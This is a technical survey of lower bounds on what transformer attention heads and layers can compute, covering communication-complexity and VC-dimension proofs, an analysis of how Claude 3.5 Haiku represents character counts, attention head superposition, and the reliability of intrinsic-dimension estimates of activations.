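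Their theorem guarantees an average squared error of at most ε with two layers of $c_2d^3/\varepsilon^2$ rank-one heads, for some constant $c_2$. The number of heads is polynomial in d, but for d = 8,192, d³ alone is 5.5 × 10¹¹.

A much smaller construction works with ordinary softmax heads. The two candidates carry the labels +1 and −1 in a spare coordinate. In the first layer, each of 64 rank-128 heads scores the candidates on its own block of 128 coordinates, with scores small enough for softmax to be almost linear, and copies only the label. The heads' outputs add up to a number nearly proportional to $x^\top y$. In the second layer, each head scores a candidate by multiplying this number by the candidate's label and a large constant. It then copies one block of the higher-scoring candidate. Two layers of ordinary size are enough for every input except near-ties.

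With more candidates, each needs its own label. N perpendicular labels take up N dimensions, so this construction works only for N up to r. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no transformer with fixed weights and r < d can approximate the task for every N, however many layers it has. Even a proof would leave open using a larger transformer for each particular N. Their main experiment gave the tokens no position encodings, so those models had no ready-made labels for counting votes.

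### Counting the bits that cross a text

Another family of bounds measures how much information one layer can bring together from different parts of a text. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky study a task they call Match3. Each of N tokens is a whole number, and the output for token i must say whether the text contains two numbers that add up with $x_i$ to a multiple of M. They prove that for large N and any M ≥ N + 1, no single layer computes Match3 on every input if

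$$rHp\le\frac{cN}{\log\log N}$$

for a certain constant c. MLPs before and after the layer may compute any function of a single token's vector.

The proof uses a game for two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a set of whole numbers from 1 to n, and they want to know whether the sets share a member. If Alice sends Bob one message and he must then decide, the message needs at least n bits. Bob's set might contain only the number i, for any i, so he must be able to work out from the message whether each i is in Alice's set. Each of the $2^n$ possible sets Alice could have therefore needs a different message.

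A layer that computes Match3 would let them manage with less:

1. They set M = 10n and write a text of 2n + 1 tokens. For each i, Alice writes i if it is in her set and 5n if not. Bob writes 5n − i if i is in his set and 5n if not. The last token is always 5n.
2. The numbers i and 5n − i add up with the last token to 10n, and no other pair gives a multiple of 10n. The output at the last token therefore says whether the sets overlap.
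3. Let $s_j$ be the score that a head gives token j, and let $v_j$ be the r numbers that it takes from that token. Leaving out the last token, which both people know, the head's output is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{Alice}}e^{s_j}v_j+\sum_{\text{Bob}}e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_{\text{Alice}}e^{s_j}+\sum_{\text{Bob}}e^{s_j}}.$$

4. Alice calculates her two sums for every head and sends them to Bob. He adds his own, completes the calculation and reads off the answer.

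Her message has H(r + 1)p bits, so H(r + 1)p must be at least n, which is about N/2. This version is simpler than the theorem because it fixes M and ignores rounding in the sums.

In this argument, r is the rank of the value-output matrix. A full-rank query-key matrix would not lengthen Alice's message. In the nearest-point theorem, by contrast, the difficulty comes entirely from the rank of the comparison.

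Two layers with small heads can handle the texts in this game. The first layer checks, at each of Bob's tokens, whether an earlier token has the matching number. Sanford and his co-authors prove that one head with r = 3 can find such pairs. The second layer checks, at the last token, whether there was a match anywhere. For Match3 in general, they conjecture that adding layers does not help unless the depth or some other measure of size grows like a power of N. They also doubt that language modelling needs such searches, because related words such as a subject, verb and object are usually close together or can be linked in pairs.

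*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) applies the same method to function composition. The input text lists the n values of a function g and the n values of a function h, followed by a number x, and the layer must output h(g(x)). If H(r + 1)p < n log n, the theorem guarantees that the layer has some probability of error, but not that it usually fails.

### Unlimited precision

Counting bits gives no bound if the numbers can have unlimited precision. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, points out that a softmax layer could then store the whole text in the digits of its output, and a large enough MLP could compute any function of the text from that output. He therefore limits the size of the MLP after the attention layer instead of the precision.

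His method uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a family of yes-or-no functions can produce every combination of answers. Suppose a text contains a position i and a list of n yes-or-no entries, and the task is to report entry i. Each list defines a function of i, and together these functions produce every combination of answers on the n positions, so their VC dimension is n. In a one-layer transformer, the list affects the answer only through the H(r + 1) sums from the game above. These sums are now arbitrary real numbers, but a family of functions defined by few real parameters and a small MLP still has a low VC dimension.

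Kozachinskiy et al. developed the method in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025). They prove that one layer cannot compose two functions on n values if its size, including the output MLP, grows more slowly than every positive power of n.

*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) bounds the VC dimension of a transformer with free weights by a multiple of n⁴, where n is the length of the input. The set of all yes-or-no functions of n bits has VC dimension $2^n$, so for long inputs no fixed architecture can compute all of them, even with real-valued arithmetic. Like other bounds on a whole class, this one does not show that any particular function is impossible to compute.

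### Several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove the first lower bound for several layers that does not rely on an unproved conjecture. The text contains tables for L functions, followed by a query $w_1,\dots,w_L$, and the model must calculate

$$i_1=f_1(w_1),\quad i_2=f_2(w_2,i_1),\quad\dots,\quad i_L=f_L(w_L,i_{L-1}).$$

The table for the last function comes first. In a decoder, tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so a table's tokens have no information about which of their entries the later tables will select. The decoder therefore has to follow the chain at the final token, one step at a time.

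For L up to roughly log log n, where n is the length of the text, Chen and colleagues prove that a decoder with L layers fails if

$$rHp\le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

With one more layer, the model can do the task using a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n. A single layer is also enough if the model can write out each intermediate result before continuing, as in chain-of-thought reasoning.

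The proof treats groups of tokens as players who exchange messages once per layer. Players earlier in the text answer questions from later ones but keep no memory of the questions, because their tokens cannot attend to later tokens. An encoder, where tokens attend in both directions, needs only about log L layers for the same task. Chen and colleagues also show that a comparable bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity, so such a bound may be very hard to prove.

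### Tasks that need several searches

A task may also require a minimum number of heads. In *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025) consider tasks that combine the results of D searches through a text. For example, adding the largest number in a text to the smallest takes two searches. Each search minimises a smooth function over at least a quarter of the tokens, and the D functions have their minima at different points.

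Their model is a single layer without layer normalisation, followed by an MLP that reads the output at one special token. It must come within ε of the right answer on every input, and there are three cases:

- With H = D heads, r = 2 is enough, and the number of MLP parameters grows like a power of 1/ε that does not depend on N.
- With H < D heads, the number of parameters must grow at least like $\varepsilon^{-k}$, where

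$$k=\frac{N/4-H-D+1}{(r+1)H+1}-1.$$

- With one head whose dimension is at least N times the number of inputs per token, the head can pass the whole text to the MLP, which then does all the searching.

The lower bound assumes that no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. When H < D, at least one of the D searches has no head devoted to it. Yu and colleagues construct two texts that differ in the result of that search. The correct answers differ by at least 3ε, but the attention outputs differ only by about $\varepsilon^{k+1}$. An MLP with bounded weights must be very large to magnify such a small difference. The theorem therefore does not rule out doing the task with too few heads if the MLP is large enough.

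In a synthetic task with four searches, one-layer models with fewer than four heads made larger errors as the text got longer. With four heads, the error fell to around one in a million. Two-layer models trained to find relevant passages in search data showed a similar change at about 12 heads, as did four-layer image classifiers at about 10. These two results are weaker evidence, because nobody knows D for the real tasks and the models became wider as they gained heads. Yu and colleagues conjecture that efficient approximation with L layers of H heads each needs LH ≥ D.

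*Interleaved Head Attention* (Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) states a similar bound for attention without softmax. If a matrix A describes which tokens are related, one layer needs at least k heads to output $X, AX, \dots, A^{k-1}X$ side by side. The proof sketch assigns one head to each power of A, which shows only that k heads are enough. The lower bound still holds, because the complete output can have k times as many independent columns as one head can write. A deeper network could instead apply A repeatedly.

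### Attention without the exponential

*Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention* (Opazo, 2026) proves a much stronger bound for a different kind of attention. Kernel attention replaces the exponential $e^{s_j}$ with a nonnegative inner product of two transformed vectors, $\phi_Q(y)^\top\phi_K(x_j)$. The number of entries in each vector, R, is the feature rank. This design takes less compute for long texts because the layer can add up the keys once and use the result for every query.

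In Opazo's task, each token is a string of b bits, and the overlap of two strings is the number of positions where both have a 1. For each token, the layer must give the smallest overlap with any token in the text, with an error below 1/2 on every input. The answer must be a linear function of the head's output, plus a constant, and both may depend on the query. With two tokens, R = 1 is enough. With three tokens and b ≥ 168, one head needs

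$$R\ge2^{\,b/10-6},$$

and $R=2^b$ is enough.

To see why the third token matters, take a query x that has no overlap with y and an overlap of 3 with z. The right answers for x are 0 in the text (x, y, y), 3 in (x, z, z) and 0 in (x, y, z). The head's output is a weighted sum divided by the total weight, and the weighted sums for the first two texts always add up to twice the sum for the third. The head can therefore answer correctly only if y gets more than twice the weight of z. Opazo repeats the comparison along a chain of strings with growing overlaps, so the weights must differ by a factor exponential in b. For a suitable collection of strings, the rescaled table of weights is close to an identity matrix, so R must be large by the trace bound used earlier for approximate rank.

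The theorem does not limit softmax attention. It solves the three-token task with scores of rank b, because the exponential turns those scores into a table of rank $2^b$.

Adding heads does not remove the obstacle for kernel attention. For any fixed H, texts of H + 2 tokens require a total feature rank exponential in b, although the proved exponent shrinks rapidly as H grows. A nonlinear readout can remove the obstacle, for example when the output at the last token is the smaller of its overlaps with two earlier tokens at known positions. A head with R = 1 can copy both earlier strings into separate coordinates. If their overlaps with the query are u and v, one ReLU then gives the answer, since $\min(u,v)=u-\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)$.

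### What the bounds exclude at ordinary sizes

The softmax bounds can be compared for a layer with 64 heads, r = 128 and 16-bit numbers:

| Source | Task | Model covered | What the bound excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsel and colleagues | Nearer of two random points | One layer, no MLP after it | Squared error much below 0.18 in 8,192 dimensions |
| *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* | Match3 | One layer, any MLPs | Exact answers beyond about 264,000 tokens, by the simplified argument |
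| *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* | Composing two functions | One layer, any MLPs | Error-free answers for functions on more than about 10,000 values |
| Chen and colleagues | Composing L functions | Decoder with L layers, any MLPs | For L = 1, nothing below about 10⁸² tokens |
| Yu and colleagues | Combining 65 searches | One layer, bounded weights | Nothing below about 33,500 tokens |

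The limit for Chen and colleagues' theorem rises steeply with each added layer, so the theorem rules out nothing for any real model. It is valuable because it proves that making up for missing depth can require a much wider model.

The bit-counting proofs for one layer also assume that each token's vector depends only on that token. In a deep transformer, this is true only of the first attention layer. By the second layer, a token's vector can contain the result of a search through everything before it, so Alice could no longer calculate her sums from her half of the text alone.

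The nearest-point theorem does not need that assumption, but it depends on how the points are distributed. In 8,192 dimensions, the inner products of two random candidates with y typically differ by about 0.016. Randomly compressing the vectors to 128 dimensions changes this difference by about 0.13, so even the best head of rank 128 chooses correctly only about 54% of the time. If the right candidate's inner product with y were larger by 0.5, the compressed comparison would be correct more than 99.9% of the time. The relevant d is the number of dimensions in which the candidates vary. If they all lie in a known 128-dimensional subspace, a head with r = 128 can compare them exactly.

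These bounds can still refute a specific proposal about a trained model. If someone claims that the first attention layer alone composes two tables of 20,000 entries each without error, the bit count rules this out for any weights. If the model does give the right answers, later layers must do part of the composition, or the model must write out intermediate results.

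## Claims that one head cannot build a representation alone

The head-count theorems above concern the answers a model can give. A claim that one head cannot build a particular internal representation needs a different test, because another representation might lead to the same answers. Gurnee and colleagues made such a claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of the character count.

### The character count as a curve

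The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gave one mean vector for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions account for 95% of the variance of these vectors, and the vectors trace a twisting curve within the subspace those directions span.

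The model uses this subspace to predict line breaks. The researchers took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the activations' components in the subspace with their averages for other character counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the subspace had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a line break.

The researchers give two reasons why a curve is more useful than a straight line. First, a straight line has to keep 150 counts apart, so either neighbouring counts lie close together or the largest counts need very long vectors. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep the counts apart using vectors of similar length. Second, attention has to compare the count with the text's line width. If each is represented by a single number, their inner product is proportional to the count times the width, which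 doesn't peak where the two match. If each lies on a curve, the query-key matrix can rotate one curve against the other so that the score peaks when the count is slightly below the width.

Neither reason proves that the task requires a curve. A head could instead copy the width to the current token along a separate direction, and a neuron could subtract the count from it. This would take one dimension per quantity, but it would need enough precision to distinguish the counts.

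### Straight outputs that add up to a curve

Five heads in the model's first layer (layer 0) do most of the early counting. As the count grows, the average output of each head moves along an almost straight line. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, meaning they account for 93% of its variance. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach an R² of 0.97.

Straight outputs can add up to a curve because the heads respond to different parts of the line of text. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens, then gradually shifts to recent tokens, and then changes little. The sum therefore moves mainly in one head's direction at first and in another's later, like the path of ReLU activations that turns at each whole number.

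If every head's output lay exactly on a line, H heads could fill at most H dimensions, so five such heads could not produce a six-dimensional curve on their own. In Haiku, the sixth dimension could come from several sources. The layer-0 heads' outputs are only approximately straight, layer-1 heads write curves of their own, and the MLP layers also contribute.

### What a single head can trace

A head's output is a linear combination of its inputs, so the curvature already in those inputs limits the curvature of the output. Gurnee and colleagues conclude from this that a strongly curved output requires several heads, each supplying a piece, if the MLP layers contribute nothing to the representation.

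This is correct if the attention weights are fixed, because the output is then a linear function of the token vectors, and a linear map sends a straight line to a straight line or a point. But a head's attention weights usually change from one text to another, and they clearly do in the counting heads.

As the attention weights vary, the head's output can be any weighted average of its value vectors, which are the token vectors multiplied by the value-output matrix. The set of these averages is the convex hull of the value vectors. If there are only two different value vectors, the hull is the segment between them, so the output always stays on that segment. If there are three that do not lie on one line, the hull is a triangle, and the output can trace a curve inside it.

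Softmax can easily produce one. Let the three value vectors be $v_0, v_1, v_2$, and let their scores be $0$, $t+\ln 2$ and $2t$, where t is a number in the query. With $q=e^t/(1+e^t)$, the output is

$$(1-q)^2v_0+2q(1-q)v_1+q^2v_2.$$

As t rises, the output moves along a parabola from near $v_0$ to near $v_2$, bending towards $v_1$. The three inputs stay fixed, so the curve comes entirely from the changing weights.

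The same construction works in more dimensions. If there are k + 1 sources and source j has the score $\ln\binom kj+jt$, the attention weights are $\binom kj q^j(1-q)^{k-j}$. The output then traces a curve that spans k dimensions, provided that the value vectors do not all lie in a flat subspace of fewer than k dimensions. The scores have rank two for any k, since each is a constant for the source plus a multiple of t, but the value-output matrix needs rank k. A head with r = 6 and seven suitable sources can therefore trace a curve that spans six dimensions.

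| Attention weights | Value vectors | What one head's output can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Moving along a line | A line |
| Varying | Two different vectors | Part of a segment |
| Varying | Three, not on one line | A curve inside a triangle |
| Varying | k + 1 in general position, k ≤ r | A curve that spans k dimensions |

These theorems imply that a head cannot write outside the smallest flat subspace that contains its value vectors, but it can produce curvature that its inputs lack. Rank doesn't prevent a head from representing the character count either, since the representation needs only six dimensions and most heads have 64 to 128.

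Ordinary text may not meet the construction's requirements. Every text must contain seven suitable kinds of source, and the query must already contain t. In layer 0, a token's vector contains no information about the rest of the line, so a head there can respond to the line's length only through which tokens are available to it and how far away they are. A head in layer 1 could get t from an earlier head's output.

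### How far this applies to Haiku

An appendix to the study shows that one head can count characters. In its toy model, each token since the last line break gets the same small attention weight α, and the line break gets the rest. The line break's value vector is zero, and the other tokens' value vectors all point in one direction, with lengths proportional to the tokens' character counts. The output is then α times the line's character count so far, on lines of up to 1/α tokens. The claim that one head is not enough therefore applies only to building the curved representation.

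Haiku's real heads have more than two kinds of source. The head L0H1, for example, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. When it attends only to the line break, it writes in the directions for counts of 5 to 20. When it does not attend to the line break, its default output is a count of about 40, which it lowers if the tokens it attends to are short and raises if they are long. The line break, short tokens and long tokens are three kinds of source, so the head's output can range over a triangle if their value vectors do not lie on one line.

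The reported straight lines may partly result from averaging. Gurnee and colleagues plot each head's average output over many prompts. If a head attends to about the same mix of short and long tokens at every count, its average output lies close to the segment between the line break's value vector and an average token's value vector. Outputs on individual prompts could still vary in a second direction.

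The inputs to layer 0 are also curved. When the researchers averaged the token embeddings by token length, from 1 to 14 characters, the averages lay roughly on a circle with an additional oscillation. Three dimensions captured 70% of their variance. Even under the study's own reasoning, a layer-0 head therefore has some curvature to use.

The condition about MLP layers holds only approximately. The attention heads affect the count representation four times as much as the MLPs do, which is a good reason to study the heads first, but the MLPs still have some effect. One counting head followed by an MLP layer could build a curved representation, since ReLU neurons can bend a straight line into many dimensions, as in the earlier example.

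Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a single head's output varies too little. No theorem establishes this for heads in general, because doubling a head's value-output matrix quadruples the variance of its output. The claim may well be true of the trained heads, whose weights have a particular size.

The measurements therefore support the claim that Haiku uses several heads to build the representation, but they do not show that one head would be insufficient. Testing that would require training a comparable model with a single counting head and checking what representation it formed.

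#### The heads that detect the end of the line

The case for several heads is stronger in the model's next step, which computes how many characters remain on the line. Heads that the study calls boundary heads attend to the last line break when the character count is close to the line's width. Each responds most at a different distance from the end of the line. One gives nearly the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17.

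The two-source result explains this. If everything other than the line break contributes about the same vector, the head's output depends on one number, the attention weight on the line break. That weight rises to a peak and then falls as the end of the line approaches, so it takes most of its values at two different distances. Later components cannot distinguish those two distances using this head's output alone.

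A second head that peaks elsewhere resolves the ambiguity. Each boundary head's average outputs are almost one-dimensional, but the heads' sum follows a curve in two dimensions, which hold 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. The researchers report that after finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted others. The argument was a good guide to where to look, but it does not rule out a single head whose attention rises steadily towards the end of the line.

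### A count that failed: attention head superposition

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reported a toy model whose task seemed to require more heads than the model had. The task was to learn skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the present token is B, predict C". In the hardest version, all the rules had the same A but different Bs and Cs. For example, if 0 appeared earlier, one rule predicts 4 after a 1 and another predicts 5 after a 2.

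A head that attends from B back to A writes the same vector whatever B is, because its value-output matrix acts only on A. The researchers concluded that one head could not follow several such rules without errors. When they trained one-layer models on more of these rules than the models had heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads. They called this attention head superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons.

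Two months later Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) corrected the interpretation. Two heads are enough for a large number of these rules, with zero loss:

1. The copying head always attends to the present token B and raises the score of the C that goes with it, as if A had appeared.
2. The negative copying head attends to A if A is present, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to B and writes exactly the negative of the first head's output.

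If A is present, only the first head's output remains, and the model predicts C. If A is absent, the outputs cancel and every token is equally likely. The number of heads does not depend on the number of rules.

The original argument was right that one head fails, at least if no other path contributes to the prediction. When A is absent from the text, the head must give every possible next token the same score. Adding A moves the output towards A's value vector and leaves the relative attention weights of the other tokens unchanged. The token whose score A's value vector raises most therefore always scores highest, whatever B is, so the head cannot implement two rules that share A but have different Cs.

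The mistake was to go from "one head cannot follow two rules" to "more rules than heads", which assumes that each rule needs its own head. But most of the information about C is in B, which the head can read directly by attending to the current token. A only has to switch the prediction on or off. Softmax makes this possible because attention that goes to A no longer goes to B. A list of skip-trigrams leaves out this competition between tokens.

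Some models need only the negative copying head. The first head's output depends only on the current token, so in a model with trained embeddings, the direct path from input embedding to output layer could supply the same scores. The toy models had trivial embeddings, which presumably prevented this.

In the trained models, each head handled a subset of the rules, a less clean division of the work than in the two-head solution. After this analysis, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of the example, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space.

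A slightly different task shows how misleading a count of rules can be. Every text contains two signal tokens, each of one of four kinds, and the model must name the unordered pair, for which there are ten possibilities. One head of rank two can do this:

1. Give the four kinds the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 7.
2. Let the head divide its attention equally between the two signal tokens. Its output then contains the average x of their two numbers, which is different for each of the ten pairs.
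3. Give the pair whose average is z the score $2xz-z^2$. This equals $x^2-(x-z)^2$, so it is highest when z = x.

The scores depend only on x and a constant, which is why rank two is enough.

Researchers continued to study superposition across heads after the correction. A later toy model in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability reports, used a target made from five heads with random, sparse attention patterns and value-output weights. The researchers trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce this target. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues write that a toy model of attention features in superposition was part of why their team prioritized the subject.

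A counting argument works better for this kind of target. Before the final nonlinearity, the target's output is $\sum_h V_hXA_h$, where $A_h$ is the attention pattern of head h and $V_h$ is its value-output matrix. Suppose the patterns are fixed, the five $A_h$ are linearly independent, and the five $V_h$ are too. Then no sum of four such terms gives the same output for every X, though four heads may still be able to approximate it.

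### A count that held: forecasting with fixed attention

Chen, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Patch Attention Wisely*, prove a bound of this kind for models that predict the next values of a time series. Such models often cut the history into equal pieces, called patches, and treat each patch as a token. Let there be N patches $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of ℓ observations each. Head h gives patch j the weight $a_{hj}$, and the forecast is a single number:

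$$\hat y=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_{hj}\,b_h^\top x_j .$$

The vector $b_h$ combines the head's value weights with the model's output weights. Since the forecast is one number, each head contributes only one such vector, however large the head's dimension $r$ is.

The total weights on the past observations form a table B, with one row per patch and one column per position within a patch. Row j is $\sum_h a_{hj}b_h^\top$, so each head adds a table of rank one and B has rank at most H. If the best forecast has a table of rank three, one or two heads cannot produce it.

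The proof depends on several restrictions:

- The model has one attention layer, with no residual or MLP path around it.
- The attention weights depend on a patch's position but not on its content.
- Every patch passes through the same linear value map.
- The forecast is a linear function of the heads' outputs.

The permitted error enters through the Eckart–Young theorem. Let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ be the singular values of the best table, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the observed history. The excess risk, which is the mean squared error beyond that of the best linear forecast, is at least

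$$\lambda\sum_{k>H}\sigma_k^2 .$$

Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated series in which each value is 0.3 times the sum of the values 5, 30 and 59 steps earlier, plus noise. They cut a history of 64 observations into eight patches of eight. The three nonzero weights then fall in different rows and different columns of the table, so it has rank three, and its three nonzero singular values all equal 0.3. They trained models with one to four heads on 100 series and repeated the experiment 20 times:

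| Heads | Proven minimum excess risk | Average excess risk after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18λ | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.09λ | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.011 |

The series has variance 1, so λ is at most 1 and the minimum for one head is at most 0.18. The theorem guarantees only the values in the middle column. The last column also includes errors from limited data and imperfect training, so it is not zero for three heads.

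The pattern held for other history lengths and for forecasts further ahead. The second and third heads lowered the average risk in all 12 settings, and the fourth lowered it in none. When the researchers changed the three weights to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, the third head lowered the average risk in only nine of the 12. When the third singular value is small, the proven minimum for two heads is also small, and a third head adds coefficients that the model has to estimate from limited data.

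Chen and colleagues state that the result implies no minimum number of heads if the attention weights can depend on the history. The table still has rank at most H for each history, but it can change from one history to the next. If the weights could be any function of the whole history, one head could produce almost any forecast by attending to a single patch and scaling its contribution to match.

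A nonlinear decoder does not necessarily help. Chen and colleagues prove that if the data are Gaussian and later layers receive only the same k linear measurements of each patch, the smallest achievable error is that of the best table of rank k. This holds for decoders of any size, because the best forecast of a Gaussian variable from linear measurements is linear. Since k is the number of measurements per patch, not the number of heads, this version limits the width of the patch encoding.

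The required number of heads also depends on how the model divides the history into patches. With patches of a single observation, the table for the same forecast has one column, so it has rank one and one head is enough. However, the model must then estimate 64 coefficients, compared with 39 degrees of freedom for three heads and patches of eight. In another simulation, where the best table was nearly rank one, a one-head model trained on five series had a mean squared error of 0.239 with single observations and 0.184 with patches of eight. With 200 series, the errors were almost equal, at 0.172 and 0.170.

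## What the measured dimension of activations can exclude

Designers choose a network's ranks and number of heads, but the number of dimensions its activations occupy depends on training and on the inputs, so researchers have to measure it. Residual streams thousands of numbers wide often have an estimated intrinsic dimension of about ten. Whether such a low estimate rules out an algorithm that keeps track of hundreds of things depends on what those things are and on how researchers made the estimate.

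### Two quantities called dimension

Linear dimension comes from the covariance matrix of the activations. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along perpendicular directions, the principal components, and the number of nonzero eigenvalues is the exact linear dimension. Noise makes almost all of them nonzero in practice. Researchers therefore count the components needed to reach some share of the variance, often 95% or 99%, or they calculate the participation ratio,

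$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which equals q when q eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The two summaries can disagree enormously. If one component has half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 4.0, but it takes 981 components to reach 99%.

Intrinsic dimension is harder to measure because the set of activations may be curved. The usual estimators rely on the distances between neighbouring points. In a d-dimensional set with roughly constant density, the number of points within a distance t of a given point grows like $t^d$. Let $T_1(x)$ and $T_2(x)$ be the distances from x to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Then $(T_1/T_2)^d$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and $\log(T_2/T_1)$ has an average of 1/d. The TwoNN estimator inverts the average over n sampled points:

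$$\hat d_{\text{TwoNN}}=\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{T_2(x_i)}{T_1(x_i)}\right]^{-1}.$$

The nearest-neighbour likelihood estimator uses the first k neighbours of each point,

$$\hat d_k(x)=\frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k}\big(\log T_k(x)-\log T_j(x)\big)},$$

and then averages over the points. A third estimator, GRIDE, compares a neighbour with one twice as far down the list, such as the 64th with the 128th. All three depend on small differences. In ten dimensions, the second neighbour is typically about 10% farther away than the first. In 37 dimensions, it is 3% farther away, and in 1,000 dimensions 0.1%.

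The neuroscientists Jazayeri and Ostojic proposed in 2021 that intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the activity encodes, while linear dimension, which they call embedding dimension, reflects how the network processes them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is one variable, but the curve that represents it needs six dimensions, which allow a linear readout to peak at a particular count.

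### Measured values in language models

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open-weight models and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at the last token of each prompt. The estimates were mostly between 5 and 37, in models with widths from 768 to 4,096. For MLP outputs, the estimated dimension rose over the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell.

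A similar rise and fall occurs on ordinary text. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, using 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a large mixed corpus. The estimated dimensions were of order ten. They peaked between about layers 7 and 20 in four models and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth. Shuffling the words made the peak much smaller, and untrained models had no peak. At the peak, a passage's nearest neighbours differed from those in the first layer, and simple classifiers began to recover grammar and meaning well.

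*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of dimension in the same models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The TwoNN estimate was about ten regardless of the model's width. The number of principal components needed for 99% of the variance grew in proportion to the width and was of order 1,000 in the larger models. The activations therefore spread over much of the available space, but around each point they appear to vary in only about ten directions.

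Two papers measured the dimension of activations while models wrote out answers. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, recorded the last token's activation at every step of an answer. The estimated dimension fell with depth, often to less than ten, but lower values did not reliably go with better reasoning. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the likelihood estimator to steps from solutions to school mathematics problems. They found the lowest values in the middle layers, where Cheng and her co-authors had found the highest. The difference may come from the samples, because Cheng and her co-authors compared the ends of separate passages, whereas a step in a solution can have other steps of the same solution as its neighbours.

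### Why an estimate is not an upper bound

If a layer's activations on some set of inputs have intrinsic dimension k, no readout made of ordinary network layers can recover more than k independent continuous variables from them. When the activations lie in a flat k-dimensional space, invariance of domain extends this limit to every continuous readout. A proposed algorithm that must hold k + 1 such variables in that layer on those inputs therefore does not correctly describe the network.

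This inference is valid, but it requires an upper bound on the dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) notes that papers usually describe their estimates as lower bounds, because the estimators tend to underestimate high dimensions. An estimate of "at least ten" cannot rule out an algorithm for needing too many variables. The exact linear dimension is an upper bound, since a set cannot have more dimensions than the flat subspace containing it. In the models that Lee and her co-authors measured, however, even the 99% count was proportional to the width, so this bound adds little to what the architecture already implies.

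#### Too few samples

Eckmann and Ruelle showed in 1992 how quickly the number of samples needed grows. They considered estimators that count pairs of points closer together than some distance t. In a set of diameter D, a pair is that close with probability of about $(t/D)^d$, and N points form roughly N² pairs. To expect even one close pair, the researcher needs

$$d\le\frac{2\log N}{\log(D/t)}.$$

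If two points count as close when they are within a tenth of the data's diameter of each other, the largest dimension that can be measured from $N$ points is $2\log_{10}N$, which is 8 for 10,000 points. Measuring a dimension of 37 this way would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ points.

TwoNN has no such ceiling because it uses the nearest points however far away they are, but when they are far away, the estimate no longer describes a small neighbourhood. With 10,000 random points in a 37-dimensional ball, the point closest to the centre is typically 78% of the way to the surface. Most points also lie near the surface, where the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than the formula assumes. Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the likelihood estimator on 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, and both underestimated the dimension by more as the true dimension increased.

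This bias alone is unlikely to explain estimates near ten. For 1,000 independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, an approximate calculation gives a TwoNN estimate of about 180 from 10,000 samples, which is far below the true dimension of 1,000 but still far above ten. Unequal variances can lower the estimate much more, because a variable that hardly changes the distances between neighbours barely affects the estimate.

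Estimates can also be too high. *IdEst* (2026) places points evenly along a helix, which has dimension one. TwoNN's estimate grows without limit as points are added, and the likelihood estimator also fails to reach one. A straight line shows why TwoNN fails. Every evenly spaced point except the two at the ends is equally far from its first and second neighbours, so the logarithm of the ratio of those distances is zero. For 200 such points, TwoNN gives 144. TwoNN assumes that points are randomly scattered, but a network's activations may not be.

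#### Estimates that rise from layer to layer

Schulte and Rügamer's main objection is that the estimates rise in the early layers, although the true dimension can only fall or stay the same from layer to layer because networks are Lipschitz maps on bounded inputs. The estimates rise in image networks, even within a single class of images, and in all three language models that Schulte and Rügamer tested. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

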